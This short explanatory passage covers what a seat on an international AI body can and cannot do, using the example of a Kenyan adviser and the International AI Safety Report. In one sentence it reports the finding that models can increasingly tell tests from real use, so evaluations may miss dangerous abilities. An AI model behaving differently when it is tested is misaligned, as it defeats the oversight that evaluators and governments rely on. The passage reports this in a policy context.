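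A seat on an international body does not include the right to inspect a model or give orders to its developer. The International AI Safety Report makes no specific policy recommendations and can only summarize evidence that researchers are able to obtain. It finds that models are becoming able to distinguish tests from real use, so an evaluation may miss a dangerous ability. A Kenyan adviser can make sure the government knows about this problem, but the seat does not give Kenyan testers internal access to models to investigate it.
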